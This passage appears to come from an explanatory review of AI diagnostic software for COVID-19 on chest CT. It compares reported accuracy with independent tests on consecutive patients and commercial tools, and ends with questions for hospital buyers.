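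Other reader studies have similar limits. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a systematic review, lists 19 studies of various chest conditions in which doctors read the images first without a program and later with one. Three of the four COVID-19 studies found a significant gain in sensitivity, and the fourth found shorter reading times. If half the readers had started with the program, researchers could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

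In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis*, five Wuhan radiologists read sets of CT scans, such as one from 50 patients with COVID-19 and 50 with other pneumonia. They knew which diagnoses were possible, whereas doctors in an emergency department aren't given a list of possible diagnoses.

*Integrating deep learning CT-scan model, biological and clinical variables* compares two scores for COVID-19 severity. Both include age, sex, oxygen saturation, urea and platelets. One adds a network's reading of the scan, and the other adds the radiologist's estimate of how much lung is affected. On average, the score with the network's reading had the same AUC as the other in one group of patients and an AUC 0.04 higher in another, and most of the differences were not significant. A severity program may therefore save work without improving the prediction.

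### Testing on patients as they arrive

Ali-M3's developers reported 98.5% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. They collected patients with COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia as separate groups, which leaves out many of the doubtful cases in between. Ikenoue and colleagues tested Ali-M3 on 617 consecutive symptomatic patients at 11 Japanese hospitals, 289 of whom had a positive RT-PCR. Sensitivity fell to 80.6% and specificity to 68.3%.

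The lower cut-off suggested for ruling out COVID-19 gave 89.2% sensitivity and 43.2% specificity. Among the study's 617 patients, it would flag about 444 and clear 173, of whom about 31 (18%) would be infected. A negative result is therefore a weak basis for moving someone to an open ward. In 86 people without symptoms, the AUC was only 0.62.

Dutch researchers built CORADS-AI to imitate radiologists' ratings on CO-RADS, a five-step scale of how strongly a scan suggests COVID-19. Lessmann and Sánchez (2020) tested it on consecutive emergency patients. Its agreement with eight human readers averaged a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Born and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 at the original hospital and 0.88 elsewhere, and note that few of the patients had other diseases.

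A European consortium of hospitals and companies developed another CO-RADS program for clinical use, and independent researchers tested it before it reached the market. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* reports that the program's agreement with radiologists fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.62 on 374 patients from five other hospitals. The 0.78 figure was probably too high, because the consortium had dropped 409 scans on which every reader gave a different score.

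### Four commercial tools

The Cambridge reviewers found no published model fit for clinical use, but companies were already developing products. In *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* (2021), Jungmann, Müller and colleagues invited nine companies to analyse 500 scans from two German university hospitals, and four took part: contextflow, icometrix, Infervision and Siemens. The scans came from 50 patients with COVID-19 and 450 patients examined in 2018. Two radiologists read the same scans and, like the software, had no clinical information.

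| Reader | Scans analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who were infected | Specificity when the scan showed ground-glass opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 497 | 96% | 62% | 21% | 15% |
| Company 2 | 174 | 77% | 31% | 24% | 39% |
| Company 3 | 498 | 62% | 80% | 25% | 46% |
| Company 4 | 498 | 85% | 60% | 19% | 53% |
| Radiologist 1 | 498 | 92% | 88% | 44% | 52% |
| Radiologist 2 | 498 | 79% | 92% | 50% | 67% |

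The most sensitive tool missed two infected patients and raised 171 false alarms, while Radiologist 1 missed four and raised 56. The tool flagged 85% of the uninfected patients who had ground-glass opacity, so it was mostly detecting opacity. The tools also disagreed with each other (the highest kappa between any two was 0.37 on these scans), so the choice of supplier would have changed which patients a hospital isolated.

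The sensitivities apply only to visible disease, because the analysis left out two infected patients whose scans looked normal. Company 2's tool could not read the 64% of scans made with a contrast agent. All four tools were still in development. The researchers did not reveal which result belonged to which company, so a buyer can conclude that such tools need local testing but can't tell which one to avoid.

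### Installed and authorised programs

Some hospitals began using these programs without this kind of evidence. *COVID-19 Detection in Computed Tomography Images with 2D and 3D Approaches* (Ahmed, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) reports that a program at Istanbul University's Cerrahpaşa medical school flags suspected cases while the patient is still in the CT room. This is the Istanbul system that kept most of its accuracy on scans from Tehran. At the cut-off used for alerts, it had 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity on stored scans. Sabanci University, which helped to develop it, reports 95% accuracy in hospital use but does not give the number of patients or the reference test.

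Six hospitals had used the network described in *Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* 11,966 times by 23 March 2020. Born and colleagues describe another system that its developers installed in 16 hospitals within four weeks. Hospitals could install these programs quickly, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether doctors isolated patients sooner or made fewer mistakes.

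Counts of installations are also unreliable. The Belgian tool icolung, from icometrix, received certification in April 2020. HospiMedica's *AI Software Detects COVID-19 Patients at Early Stage* (2021) reports that more than 75 hospitals used it, but a researcher quoted in VUB's *Belgian initiative for AI lung scan analysis* mentions a rollout in 800.

The strongest evidence for icolung concerns severity. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that icolung predicted admission to intensive care and death in hospital. The project collected data on more than 10,000 patients, but only 8,852 had scans that met icolung's technical requirements.

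Regulatory approval does not establish that a tool benefits patients. Japan's medical devices regulator approved Ali-M3 and, during the approval process, confirmed the reliability of the data in which Ikenoue and colleagues found 68.3% specificity.

In June 2021 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an account of its workshops on the pandemic response. Participants saw little sign that AI tools had made a difference. They were relying on expert judgement rather than measurement, but the studies above give no reason to reject their view. In December 2021 Jungmann and colleagues were still calling for randomised trials.

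A trial of the classifier could turn its alerts on in randomly chosen weeks and off in others. Researchers would then compare the time to isolation, the number of patients infected in hospital and the number of uninfected patients in isolation rooms. Randomising weeks makes more sense than randomising patients, because isolating one patient also protects others on the ward.

### Different patients since 2020

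Vaccination, earlier infections and the omicron variant have made pneumonia less common among infected people, which can lower a program's sensitivity. For example, a hypothetical program that flags 95% of infected patients with visible pneumonia and 10% of those with clear lungs has a sensitivity of 82% if 85% of the infected patients have visible pneumonia, but only 44% if 40% do.

The mix of patients without COVID-19 has also changed. Ikenoue and colleagues note that Japan had very little influenza during their study and that few of their patients had any other viral pneumonia, so Ali-M3 could produce even more false positives in a normal winter.

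Increased laboratory capacity has removed much of the original reason for using CT. A rapid antigen test takes about 15 minutes and needs no scanner, and a positive result is strong evidence of infection. Even in French emergency departments in spring 2020, CT agreed with RT-PCR in only 80% of patients, rising to 86.3% after five days of symptoms, according to AuntMinnie's *Through COVID-19 pandemic, CT has shown high diagnostic accuracy*.

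CT is still useful for finding other causes of a patient's symptoms and judging how far the disease has progressed, as *A deep learning-based application for COVID-19 diagnosis on CT* (2023) explains. A program could also alert staff to unsuspected pneumonia on a scan ordered for another reason. Most of the 2020 models were not designed or tested for these tasks.

### Questions for a buyer or reviewer

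1. Which decision will the result change, and what do staff do now without it?
2. Did researchers test the version on sale, and were they independent of the supplier?
3. Did they include every eligible patient over a set period, and how many scans could the program not read?
4. Did the radiologists in the comparison have the clinical record?
5. What evidence besides a single RT-PCR result established who was infected?
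6. When did the patients have their scans, how many were vaccinated, and which other infections were circulating?
7. Has anyone measured an effect on care, including harm from false alarms?
8. Can the hospital first run the program on its own patients without showing doctors the results, and repeat this after each update?
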